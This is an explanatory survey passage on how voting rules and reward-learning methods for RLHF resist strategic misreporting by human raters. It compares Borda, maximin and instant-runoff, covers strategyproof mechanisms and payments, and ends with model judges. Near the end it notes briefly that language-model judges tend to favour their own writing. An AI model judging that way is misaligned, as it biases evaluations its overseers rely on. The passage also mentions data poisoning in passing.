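A small example shows how a single ballot can change the winner. Suppose 20 raters rank B, C, A, 20 rank C, A, B, and one ranks A, B, C. The majorities form a cycle in which A beats B and B beats C by 21 to 20, and C beats A by 40 to 1. Black's rule therefore falls back on the Borda count and selects C, the single rater's last choice. If that rater instead submits B, A, C, then B beats A by 21 to 20 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must select it.

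The same rater would need 20 copies of an honest ballot to achieve what one dishonest ballot does here. Nineteen copies tie all three responses at 60 Borda points, and the twentieth makes A win. Under Borda itself, the dishonest ballot doesn't change the winner, because C still has 60 points and B only 42.

#### Whether another rule can do better

Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats all raters alike and every response can win under some set of rankings, no bound below m − 2 can hold for every number of raters. Borda achieves a bound of exactly m − 2.

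Plurality has lower leverage than Borda when there are few raters and many responses. Its leverage is (n − 1)/2, rounded up, where n is the number of raters. With nine responses, Borda's leverage is 7, so plurality's is lower when there are fewer than 14 raters. With five raters, plurality's leverage is 2. Among rules that award points by place, either Borda or plurality always has the lowest leverage.

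A fixed bound can also help make honest voting stable. Suppose every voter can either lie or add k honest copies of their ballot. Under Borda, if k is m − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying for each voter, whatever the others do. Under a rule whose leverage grows with the electorate, there may be no k that makes honest voting stable, even with only three voters.

### Why the two verdicts differ

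Durand's measure counts the profiles in which some group can manipulate the result. Manipulation leverage measures the value of a single lie in the worst profile, relative to what honest ballots could do under the same rule.

| Rule | Durand's threshold, five responses | Leverage, five responses and n raters |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | n − 1 |
| Maximin | 0.14 | about 3n/4 |
| Plurality | 0.23 | (n − 1)/2, rounded up |
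| Copeland | 0.25 | at least n − 2 |
| Black | 0.25 | n − 1 |
| Borda | 0.50 | 3 |

(Some of the leverage figures need enough raters and responses to hold.)

The eleven-rater profile from the last section shows how a rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Four raters ranked A, B, C; five ranked B, A, C; and two ranked C, A, B. Under Borda, two B supporters could elect B by ranking A last. Two extra honest B supporters would also elect B, by 18 points to 17. Lying helps B no more here than adding the same number of honest ballots, which is why Borda has low leverage. But the profile is still manipulable, because the B supporters can easily lie and can't create new raters.

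Under maximin, all five B supporters had to lie, while two more honest supporters would have given B a majority over A, so in this profile a lie had less effect than an additional honest ballot. Maximin's high leverage comes from profiles such as the 20–20–1 cycle, where a single ballot decides which response has a majority. Such profiles are rare in large electorates, so they hardly affect Durand's rates, but a worst-case measure counts them fully however rare they are.

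Durand's measure is more useful for a developer worried about organised groups. A group can win under Borda despite low leverage, because each member can move the score difference between two responses by up to m − 2 points, where m is the number of responses. With nine responses, if a tenth of the raters move it by the maximum, they change the average difference by 0.7 points per rater, which could easily exceed the lead under honest rankings.

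Leverage is more informative when a manipulator could realistically recruit raters instead of lying. If they can cheaply add honest raters to the pool, a rule with low leverage gives them little reason to work out a lie, but it doesn't protect against the recruiting.

In both papers, adding responses makes Borda worse. Going from five responses to nine raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 and its leverage from 3 to 7. A developer who uses Borda can therefore reduce both problems by asking raters to rank fewer responses at a time, but the choice of responses also affects which one wins, as earlier sections showed.

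### Raters who know little about the others

Both measures count the lies that manipulators would find if they knew every ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied what a single voter could gain by lying with less information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting rules.

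Each network received its own utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate, the majority's preference between each pair of candidates, the size of each of those majorities, or the candidate who would win under honest voting. It then submitted a ranking. Holliday and colleagues measured how much this ranking improved the voter's expected utility compared with honest voting, as a fraction of the utility gap between that voter's best and worst candidates. A network could score below zero if its dishonest rankings produced worse results for the voter than honest ones.

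Even small networks given only the direction of each majority learned to manipulate Borda profitably. Black's rule, which uses Borda as its fallback, had much of the same weakness. Instant-runoff voting was hard for the networks to manipulate, although a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain more by manipulating it than some of the other rules.

Maximin and *Split Cycle* were the hardest rules to manipulate overall. Split Cycle is a Condorcet-consistent rule that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and selects the candidates that no remaining majority defeats. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random on a plane and had voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks gained nothing by manipulating maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson. In the other two simulated populations, large enough networks gained at least a little by manipulating each of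 the eight rules.

Different kinds of information helped by very different amounts:

- The number of first places was useful against plurality but, with six candidates, almost useless against other rules.
- The size of each majority added little to its direction, except against Borda and Black.
- Knowing only the honest winner let a network capture 30–40% of the possible profit under instant-runoff voting, but brought little or no profit against maximin and Split Cycle.

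The last result matters if raters can see which response a developer ended up preferring, since this is the easiest information to leak. Nanson's rule also shows that computational difficulty is not a reliable defense against manipulation. Finding a successful lie under it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but networks still learned to gain from lying in two of the three populations.

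These results weaken the case for Borda. A single dishonest voter, the kind of manipulator Berker and colleagues study, gains more on average from lying under Borda than under maximin, even though Borda's worst case is milder. The study tests only one manipulator at a time, not groups or what happens when everyone lies. Its method also becomes impractical with more than six candidates because the network has to choose among all possible rankings.

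### Adding a Condorcet check to instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting has the lowest manipulation rates in Durand's data, but it sometimes eliminates the Condorcet winner. One fix is to choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and use instant-runoff voting otherwise. Black's rule also chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise uses the Borda count.

Durand, Mathieu and Noirie reported in 2016 that adding such a check never makes a profile manipulable by a group if it wasn't already, even though Condorcet-consistent rules have worse manipulation rates in general. This holds if, under the original rule, any majority of the raters can make any response win when they know the other ballots. Instant-runoff voting meets this condition because a majority can rank the response first. Borda, plurality and most other common rules also meet it.

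The argument has two cases. Suppose a group can manipulate the version with the check.

1. The honest rankings have a Condorcet winner, c. As the last section showed, a group can't replace c with another Condorcet winner it prefers, so it must create a cycle and let the original rule choose. If the original rule would have selected c from the honest rankings, the same lie works against it. If it would have selected something else, a majority prefers c and could have made c win by misreporting.
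2. The honest rankings have no Condorcet winner, so both versions select the same response, w. If the lie leaves no Condorcet winner, it works just as well without the check. If it turns d into the Condorcet winner, then a majority already preferred d to w, because everyone in the group did, and that majority could have elected d under the original rule.

In every case, the original rule was already manipulable. Durand and colleagues prove that, for most common rules, the check also removes some manipulable profiles. Durand gives an example of such a profile for instant-runoff voting, with nine raters and five responses. One rater ranks A first. The other eight all rank A second and split their first places evenly among the four other responses. A has the fewest first places, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it immediately. Whichever response wins, seven of the nine raters would prefer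 A and could elect it by ranking it first. With the check, A wins. For any two rivals, five raters prefer A to both, so A is a resistant Condorcet winner and no group can manipulate the result.

A developer can therefore use a Condorcet-consistent rule with a threshold of zero. On the Netflix and FairVote data, five Condorcet-consistent variants of instant-runoff voting had rates within 3 percentage points of instant-runoff voting itself. Black's rule does much worse because of its fallback. In the eleven-rater profile, when all five B supporters bury A, Black's rule selects B, while the version that falls back on instant-runoff voting still selects A.

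The result shows only that some group, perhaps a larger one, could already manipulate the original rule in the same profile, so a single rater may still gain new opportunities to manipulate. In an earlier example, two raters ranked red, green, blue, two ranked blue, green, red, and one ranked green, red, blue. Instant-runoff voting selected red, but adding the check makes green win. One red supporter can then submit red, blue, green, which makes blue beat green by 3 to 2 and creates a cycle. The rule falls back on instant-runoff voting, and red wins again.

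Under instant-runoff voting, a response can also sometimes lose because a rater moved it up. The check only partly fixes this fault, which can still occur when there is no Condorcet winner either before or after the move.

### From thousands of voters to a few labels

Durand's smallest profile has 1,000 voters who all rank the same candidates, whereas preference datasets usually have only a few labels per pair, and often just one.

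With so few labels, one rater has more power than any voter in a large election. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters prefer one response to another, and the developer records the majority preference of a few raters drawn at random. The second column below gives the chance that the other raters' labels are evenly split, which lets one dishonest rater decide the result. The third column instead gives the chance that an organised group making up 10% of the pool supplies most of the labels for a pair.

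| Labels per pair | One rater decides | Group has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 48% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 35% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 101 | 1% | under 0.001% |

A group with a tenth of the votes never has a majority in a large election, but in a dataset with three labels per pair, it casts most of the labels on nearly 3 pairs in 100. No rule that relies on recorded majorities can correct this, so collecting more labels per pair may protect a developer more than changing the rule.

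The zero threshold of instant-runoff voting also depends on having many raters. With five responses and θ = 0.2, each rater has a 36% chance of ranking the strongest response first. To meet Durand's condition for being safe from manipulation by any group of raters, this response needs more than a fifth of the first places, among other requirements. It gets that many only 59% of the time with five raters, but almost always with 101.

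Instant-runoff voting also requires first choices, which pooled pairwise comparisons don't record, so a developer who has only those comparisons can't use it. The developer can still use maximin, ranked pairs or Schulze, which have the next-lowest threshold in the table.

The number of options is less of a problem, since the four to nine responses in OpenAI's procedure fall within the range of both datasets. The Netflix profiles may resemble preference data more closely than the elections do, because users rated films by how much they liked them, and groups could manipulate most rules far more often in the Netflix profiles than in the elections. Rankings of sampled responses may be even easier to manipulate. If the responses are mostly paraphrases of one answer, raters have little reason to rank them the same way, so θ is close to zero and every rule in the table except instant-runoff voting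 falls below its threshold.

The experiments by Holliday and colleagues most closely match a panel of 5 to 20 raters who each rank a few responses, and their results favour maximin. However, their networks usually had some information about how the other voters would vote, while a rater working alone on a labelling platform may have none. Durand's results are the better guide when hundreds of people rank the same short list, for example when a company asks the public to choose among several versions of a policy for its model.

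## What do strategic raters do to a trained model, and what does protection cost?

In an election, a rater can lie only about the order of the options, but a reward model built from features also lets raters exaggerate how much a feature matters to them or claim to care about one they don't. Researchers have proposed several defences, but most give up some average welfare, the Condorcet winner, or both.

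### Exaggerating a feature

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods designed for raters who disagree. These methods estimate a separate reward for each rater, as a weighted sum of features, and then combine the rewards, rather than pooling everyone's comparisons. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, searches for the model with the highest total reward across raters, using cautious estimates where data is limited.

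Suppose Rater 1 cares only about detail and Rater 2 only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each, while response B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 can label comparisons as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail:

| | Rater 1, true value | Rater 1, reported value | Rater 2 | Total if honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
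| Response B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from A to B. Rater 1 gains 0.25, and Rater 2 loses everything.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible. If Rater 2 instead values both features at one half, the worst-off rater gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B, so the method selects A. After the lie, Rater 1 appears to get nothing from A, and the method switches to B.

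One rater can do far more damage than this. In a ten-rater version of an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, nine raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about a minor stylistic habit, also with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Response B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on the habit and 1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A totals 8.1 and B totals 0.1. But if the method accepts weights up to 9, the tenth rater can claim a weight of 9 on bullet points. B then totals 9 and wins, although its true value to the group is still 0.1. Lowering B's score on the habit brings that value as close to zero as we like.

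This example depends on the generous limit on weights. If the developer rescaled every rater's weights to the same overall size, the tenth rater could claim at most 1 for bullet points, and A would win easily. But rescaling doesn't always solve the problem. In the two-rater example, Rater 1's false weights would become about 0.71 on detail and −0.71 on warmth, and B would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

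### What every strategyproof method loses

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. More data does not help, because the limit applies even if the method knows every reported weight exactly.

The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. It gives each response its own feature, so that a weighted sum of the features can express any ranking. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method must then be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one rater or choose between only two responses.

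The worst case extends the earlier example of a compromise that random dictatorship never selects. If ten raters value a shared second choice almost as much as their own favourites, it is worth almost 10 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. Rules that follow one rater always select a favourite. Rules restricted to two responses could select the shared choice, but if thousands of responses could be that choice, there must be at least one that the mixture almost never selects. When that response is the shared choice, the method achieves about a tenth of the possible total value.

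If no response has a negative value, a random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting the response they value most, and they value it at least as much as the best compromise. So no strategyproof method does better than a random dictatorship by this worst-case standard.

### A median for each feature

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that it could, for example, become warmer without becoming longer or less formal. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has five steps:

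1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, which gives an estimate of that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are also plausible given the data.
3. For every way of picking one plausible set of weights per rater, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Score each candidate model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
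5. Choose the model with the highest score.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. Since the features are independent, the best model has each one at its maximum if the median weight is positive and at its minimum if the median is negative. Only the median's sign matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. As with the median answer length earlier, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

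In practice, the developer must estimate the weights, and an error can flip a sign. A rater may therefore gain by lying, but with high probability the gain is at most proportional to κ·√(d/n). Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is small when those comparisons cover every direction in which a lie could push the model. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. With 768 features, as in the Habermas Machine data, √(d/n) falls below 1 only when each rater makes more than 768 comparisons.

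The bound on lost welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k·√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. The second part also depends on coverage. Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing.

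The first part relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of raters grows. This is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose the features are length, warmth and formality, and a third of the raters have each of these sets of weights: (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3). For each feature, two thirds of the raters want more of it, so the method sets all three to their maximum of 1, and every rater scores the resulting model −1. Every rater would prefer the opposite model, with all three features set to −1, which they would score +1. Adding more raters in the same proportions does not change this.

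With accurate weights and an odd number of raters, the median method selects the Condorcet winner among all possible combinations of features, if there is one. Such a winner must beat each combination that differs from it in just one feature, so it must agree with the majority on every feature. The example above has no Condorcet winner, because the only possible candidate loses unanimously to its opposite. This reasoning fails when the model has to choose from a short list of responses whose features can't be varied separately.

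### Why pooled labels reward exaggeration

Most developers pool comparisons without fitting a reward for each rater. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses how pooling affects each person's welfare and incentives.

They also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. Each query offers the model two responses, and α is the difference between their features. A model with weights θ chooses the first response with probability σ(α·θ), and its *impact* is

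ψ(θ) = the average over queries of α · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

The impact is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much more of that feature the model delivers than coin tosses would. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

Suppose half the queries offer two responses that differ by one unit of detail, and the other half offer two that differ by one unit of warmth. A model that chooses the more detailed response 90% of the time and the warmer one 30% of the time has an impact of (0.2, −0.1). Someone with a weight of 2 on detail and 1 on warmth gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Someone with weights of −1 and 3 gets −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and would be better off if the model chose at random.

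This representation is useful because welfare depends more simply on the model's impact than on its weights. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least to any desired accuracy. A developer can therefore choose an impact, subject to limits such as a minimum welfare for each person, and then solve for a model that produces it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled labels has the same impact as a lottery that answers each query by picking one of its raters at random and copying that rater's label. A rater's influence on a query therefore depends on how consistently they choose one side. The result assumes that the training queries resemble those the model later faces.

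In an example with one query and ten raters, a rater who mildly prefers the first response might choose it 60% of the time. If that rater chooses it every time instead, the model's chance of selecting it rises by 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rater in this setting always benefits from exaggerating, and would benefit further from exaggerating slightly more, however much they already do.

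Whether this counts as lying is debatable. Kleine Buening and colleagues define an honest rater as one whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true weights, so honest labels include some noise. By that definition, someone who thinks hard and always picks the response they slightly prefer is misreporting. They chose this definition because allowing raters to change individual labels would make it harder to distinguish manipulating the result from correcting one's own mistakes.

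Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof if every rater already chooses their preferred response every time, because nobody can then exaggerate a preference. This result assumes that the model uses the fitted probabilities directly. In the eleven-rater example, B supporters gained under Borda by falsely choosing C over A, but here the false label only makes the model choose C over A more often, which they dislike. If reinforcement learning instead pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring response, lowering A's score can make B win, so B supporters can again gain by burying A.

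Pooled training of this kind does not always select the Condorcet winner. In the colour profile, 40% of labels favour red over blue, so the model still chooses red some of the time.

### Voting query by query

The lottery suggests a way to remove the incentive to exaggerate. For each query, the developer records only which response each person prefers, then uses a voting rule to choose a response. The rule can be a simple majority, a weighted vote or a lottery, as long as extra support never makes a response less likely to win and a response everyone prefers always wins.

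Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such scheme is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query doesn't affect the others. On each query, an honest vote can only move the outcome towards the response they prefer. The proof depends on the votes being separate, so it doesn't extend to rules that use the comparisons between A, B and C to pick one overall winner.

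One scheme in this family uses a lottery to pick who decides each query, giving each person the same chance, which has the same effect as a random dictatorship. The developer doesn't need to store a model for every person, because a single model that answers with the right amount of randomness can give each person the same welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as desired.

With majority voting on each query, the Condorcet winner wins every comparison it appears in. But a single model that reproduces the scheme's impact doesn't have to reproduce each answer. In the earlier example of three one-sided answers and a compromise, no linear reward could rank the compromise alone in first, even if the model matches the scheme's impact. The random dictatorship doesn't select the Condorcet winner even before the developer turns it into a single model.

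#### The measured cost

Ignoring strength of preference can lead to much worse choices. Suppose nine people prefer one response by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers the other by 10. The second response has the higher total, but a random dictatorship selects the first 90% of the time, so on average it does worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain over coin tosses.

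They also calculated the loss for preferences estimated from four collections of human choices:

| Choices about | Welfare lost by the random dictatorship | Average gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The last column shows the average gap between the two sides on a query, so 66 points means a split of 83% to 17%. The loss is smaller where people agree more. The best model by total welfare, the pooled model and the random dictatorship each left some of the 2,387 raters of language-model responses worse off than coin tosses would.

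These losses are only as reliable as the estimated preferences. On held-out choices, the estimates predicted 87.8% of kidney choices correctly but only 60.1% of trolley choices. Their probabilities for the trolley choices were less accurate overall than calling every choice 50–50. Errors in the estimates make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high. The food figure comes from only 19 people.

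The calculations also assume that everyone's choices were honest, so they show what protection would cost without showing what it would prevent.

### Probability in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues accept some manipulation and try to limit how much a group can gain. They want a model that produces each response roughly in proportion to the number of raters who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal first places, but they do give an upper limit. Let u(y) be the share of raters who support y in its weakest head-to-head contest. Nobody who ranks y first can be missing from that share, so the share of first places is at most u(y). The method sets

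π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the colour profile, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the model produces blue 60% of the time and red 40%, exactly in line with first places. The match is less exact for the eleven raters, of whom four rank A, B, C, five rank B, A, C, and two rank C, A, B:

| Response | First places | Weakest support, honest | Probability, honest | Weakest support, A buried | Probability, A buried |
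|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 46% | 4 | 36% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 38% | 5 | 45% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 15% | 2 | 18% |

When all five B supporters bury A, B's probability rises from 38% to 45%. If C is worth nothing to them, they gain when A is worth less than 5/7 as much as B, so the method isn't strategyproof. But the lie only raises B's probability to its supporters' share of the raters, whereas under Borda or maximin it makes B win outright.

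The bound follows from two facts. A group that honestly ranks y first already supports it in every contest, so no lie can raise u(y). And the group can't push the other responses' combined u below the share of first places they get from everyone else. If the group makes up a share w of the raters, the probability of its favourite after any lie is therefore at most

u(y) / (u(y) + 1 − w).

For the B supporters, the limit is exactly 5/11, the 45% in the table. For a group of 10%, it is 18% if u(y) is 0.2 and 36% if u(y) is 0.5. Kim and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on u(y), (1 + w)/2, but it is much weaker and would allow the same group 55%.

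#### Trading proportionality for the Condorcet winner

No method can guarantee every group a positive fraction of its proportional share and also always select the Condorcet winner. In the colour profile, red needs some probability to represent the 40% who rank it first, but it can have none if the model always answers blue. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point between the two by setting a parameter s (β in their paper):

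π(y) is proportional to u(y) · exp(s · u(y)).

At s = 0 this is the proportional rule. As s grows, the model puts more of its probability on the response with the largest u, which is the maximin winner, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent in the limit. In the colour profile, blue's probability rises from 60% at s = 0 to 92% at s = 10 and 99% at s = 20. Protection against manipulation weakens as s increases, because the B supporters can elect B under maximin.

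Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 rankings of 20 films. Borda, which they use to represent RLHF, selected a film that raters preferred to a random one 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the proportional rule. When one group manipulated the result, it gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under Borda, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new method at s = 1. The new method allowed smaller gains than Borda or Nash learning when s was 10 or less.

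They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated raters. Increasing s from 0 to 1 raised the model's win rate against its starting version from 61.6% to 84.3%. But even at s = 0, the worst-served group's favourite colour appeared only about 9% as often as its share of raters would require. The trade-off was harder to see on ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. When the groups wanted answers with different levels of expertise, the corresponding figure was 14% for the proportional rule and 13% for DPO. The evidence that the method limits manipulation therefore comes mainly from the proof and the film rankings.

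### Reweighting raters over time

All of these methods treat disagreement as a difference in preferences. When a question has a right answer that the developer can check later, the developer can also judge raters by their record. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies this case. In its main example, a navigation company asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is true, and each driver reports a probability. The company fine-tunes its language model with DPO on a weighted average of the reports. It later learns the truth from road sensors and adjusts each driver's weight based on the driver's accuracy.

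Wanting influence can then favour honesty, if accuracy is measured in a suitable way. For example, suppose accuracy is measured by squared error and a driver believes a road is 70% likely to be congested. The driver's expected error is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%, so exaggerating tends to reduce the driver's future influence.

Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism makes truthful reporting the best strategy. They also prove that its *regret*, the accumulated shortfall from not knowing the most accurate rater in advance, grows only as √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The average doesn't go to zero under a median, even if everyone is honest, because a median never gives full weight to the most accurate rater. They extend the result to a platform that hears from only one rater per round, and show that the mechanism still works with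 a limited amount of error in the later checks.

This approach can't settle how warm or frank a model should be, because no sensor can measure the correct answer. It also doesn't preserve the Condorcet winner, and isn't meant to. A driver with an excellent record can outweigh a majority of drivers with poor records, which makes sense for traffic but is hard to defend for questions about values.

### What payments add

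The 1/k limit on strategyproof methods holds when there are no payments. With payments, a developer can charge each rater for the loss their report causes to others, as in the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism. Kleine Buening and colleagues say researchers have often extended this mechanism to RLHF.

The payment rule works in the earlier example of detail and warmth. If both raters are honest, the method selects A, which Rater 2 would also have chosen alone, so Rater 1 pays nothing and keeps a value of 0.5. If Rater 1 lies, the method selects B and Rater 2 loses 0.5. Rater 1 pays that amount and ends up with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 from being honest.

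VCG preserves honesty and selects the response with the highest total value, even when a different response is the Condorcet winner. With the first set of utilities for the colour profile, for example, it selects red although blue is the Condorcet winner.

Payments raise serious practical objections. A developer would have to charge some raters, or reduce their pay, when their unusual opinions changed the result. Raters would also need to express their preferences in money, which gives more influence to those who can spare it. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and Hao and Duan add that settling a payment for every query is costly. They also note that most existing designs cover a single round of reports, while raters who return every week can lie now to gain influence later.

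### Do real raters misreport strategically?

Most of this literature relies on arguments about incentives. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that raters might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour, and prove that this could work.

Hao and Duan cite two examples of strategic behaviour by real people. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed to have the age, experience or devices that a better-paid task required. Weather forecasters have also overstated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence, though forecasters may do this because people mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. Both examples show that people misreport when it benefits them, but neither shows raters trying to change how a model behaves. The Mechanical Turk workers wanted access to paid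 work, and a worker with that motive has little reason to deliberately rank a strong response too low.

Paid raters may have more reason to give the answers they think the developer wants. If the developer selects raters for agreement with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a rater can improve their chances of being chosen by hiding disagreement. This is also strategic misreporting, but it shifts labels towards the developer's view, and none of the voting rules or mechanisms above addresses it. Users who rate a chatbot's answers for free have a more direct interest in its future behaviour, though each contributes a tiny share of the data.

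Carelessness is easier to document than strategic answers. In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question that the same person had already answered, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of these, with no obvious motive. Under pooled training, such mistakes weaken a rater's influence, whereas exaggeration strengthens it. People may also submit false comparisons simply to damage a model. Researchers call this data poisoning and usually handle it by limiting the effect of any small fraction of corrupted data.

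Repeating questions catches careless raters but not strategic ones, who can give the same false answer twice. A developer could look for strategic behaviour by telling a random half of the raters how their labels will affect the model and comparing the two halves' answers.

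## Does the choice change when the rankings come from models?

Developers often replace human raters with *model judges*, language models prompted to score or rank responses. Judges are cheap enough that each can rank every response, which avoids the gaps in the data that weakened several of the guarantees above. But judges use different scales, make many of the same mistakes and tend to favour their own writing.

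### From scores to rankings

In the simplest arrangement, one judge's scores take the place of a reward model's. A developer with several judges could average their scores, but the judges may spread their scores differently:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Two of the three judges score B above A, but A has the higher average because Judge 1 uses more of the scale. If one judge were simply more generous and added 0.2 to all its scores, the order of the averages would not change.

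Rankings remove differences in the spread of judges' scores, but they also remove how strongly each judge preferred one option to another. If Judge 1 gave B a low score because of a serious error that the others missed, the ranking shows only that Judge 1 preferred A. A compromise is to rescale each judge's scores to the same spread before averaging.

### Comparing rules on evaluation rankings

Most comparisons of voting rules for model judges test how well the combined rankings match a reference, but don't train a model on those rankings. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote each one. For each question, the researchers combined the six rankings under several rules and compared the results with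 the models' order on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

The table shows the average correlation with the leaderboard on a set of general questions, using two standard measures. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Rule | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Copeland | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Dodgson | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Borda | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Instant-runoff | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Best single judge | 0.31 | 0.29 |

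(Dodgson's rule selects the response that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in the rankings to become the Condorcet winner.)

Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny works best, but its lead is small. The Pearson correlations vary widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The paper's average ranks are all consistent with a set of 48 questions. With that many questions, each mean correlation would be uncertain by about 0.08, which is more than the gap between Kemeny and Borda. The leaderboard is also a rough reference for single questions, because a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer.

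Instant-runoff voting did much worse than the other rules, perhaps because six judges cast only six first-place votes. Suppose the judges agree on the order of the six models, except that each puts its own answer first. Every answer then gets one first-place vote, and the tie-break can eliminate the best one immediately. Head-to-head majorities recover the agreed order, because the stronger answer in each pair wins 5 to 1, losing only the vote of the weaker answer's author. Borda recovers it too. A coding error, such as reading the order of elimination from the wrong end, could also explain the negative correlations.

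#### When the votes are right or wrong answers

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods, including many voting rules, on 20 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems. Each question was treated as a voter that preferred one model to another if the first solved it and the second did not. With 80 attempts per question, most methods ranked the models in nearly the same order as average accuracy did (mean Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95). Versions of maximin and Nanson were among the methods that differed most, and maximin's correlation fell to 0.68 on one problem set.

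This agreement is expected when each model attempts each question once. Questions that both models solve or both miss don't affect the majority margin between them, so the margin is the difference in how many they solved. The more accurate model therefore wins each pairwise majority, and the majorities cannot form a cycle. Borda gives the same order because it adds up the same margins. Rankings of responses by quality don't have this structure, so the rules can disagree more. Maximin's low figures come from a comparison with average accuracy, so they don't show that it is a poor rule for preferences.

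The paper includes an example that is relevant to judges who give pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose three of eight judges pass only X, three pass X and Y, and two pass Y and Z. X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 6 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the developer drops the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining comparisons, Y scores slightly higher than X, helped by its 3–0 record against Z. Dropping the ties leaves eight comparisons between X and Z, five between X and Y, and three between Y and Z. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives all pairs equal weight and puts X first.

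### Training on a panel's judgements

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to judge responses by a written principle, such as a preference for clear language. They had several strong models score and rank a list of responses to each prompt, then looked for a consensus. In the version they describe in detail, the judges are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The core of the consensus is the longest list of responses that meets two conditions:

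- the responses appear in that order in at least one judge's ranking;
- for every pair on the list, at least a set number of judges, for example three of the four, scored the earlier response higher.

With four judges, a majority takes at least three votes, so the list can't contain a cycle or contradict a majority. The procedure leaves out any response the judges disagree about too much.

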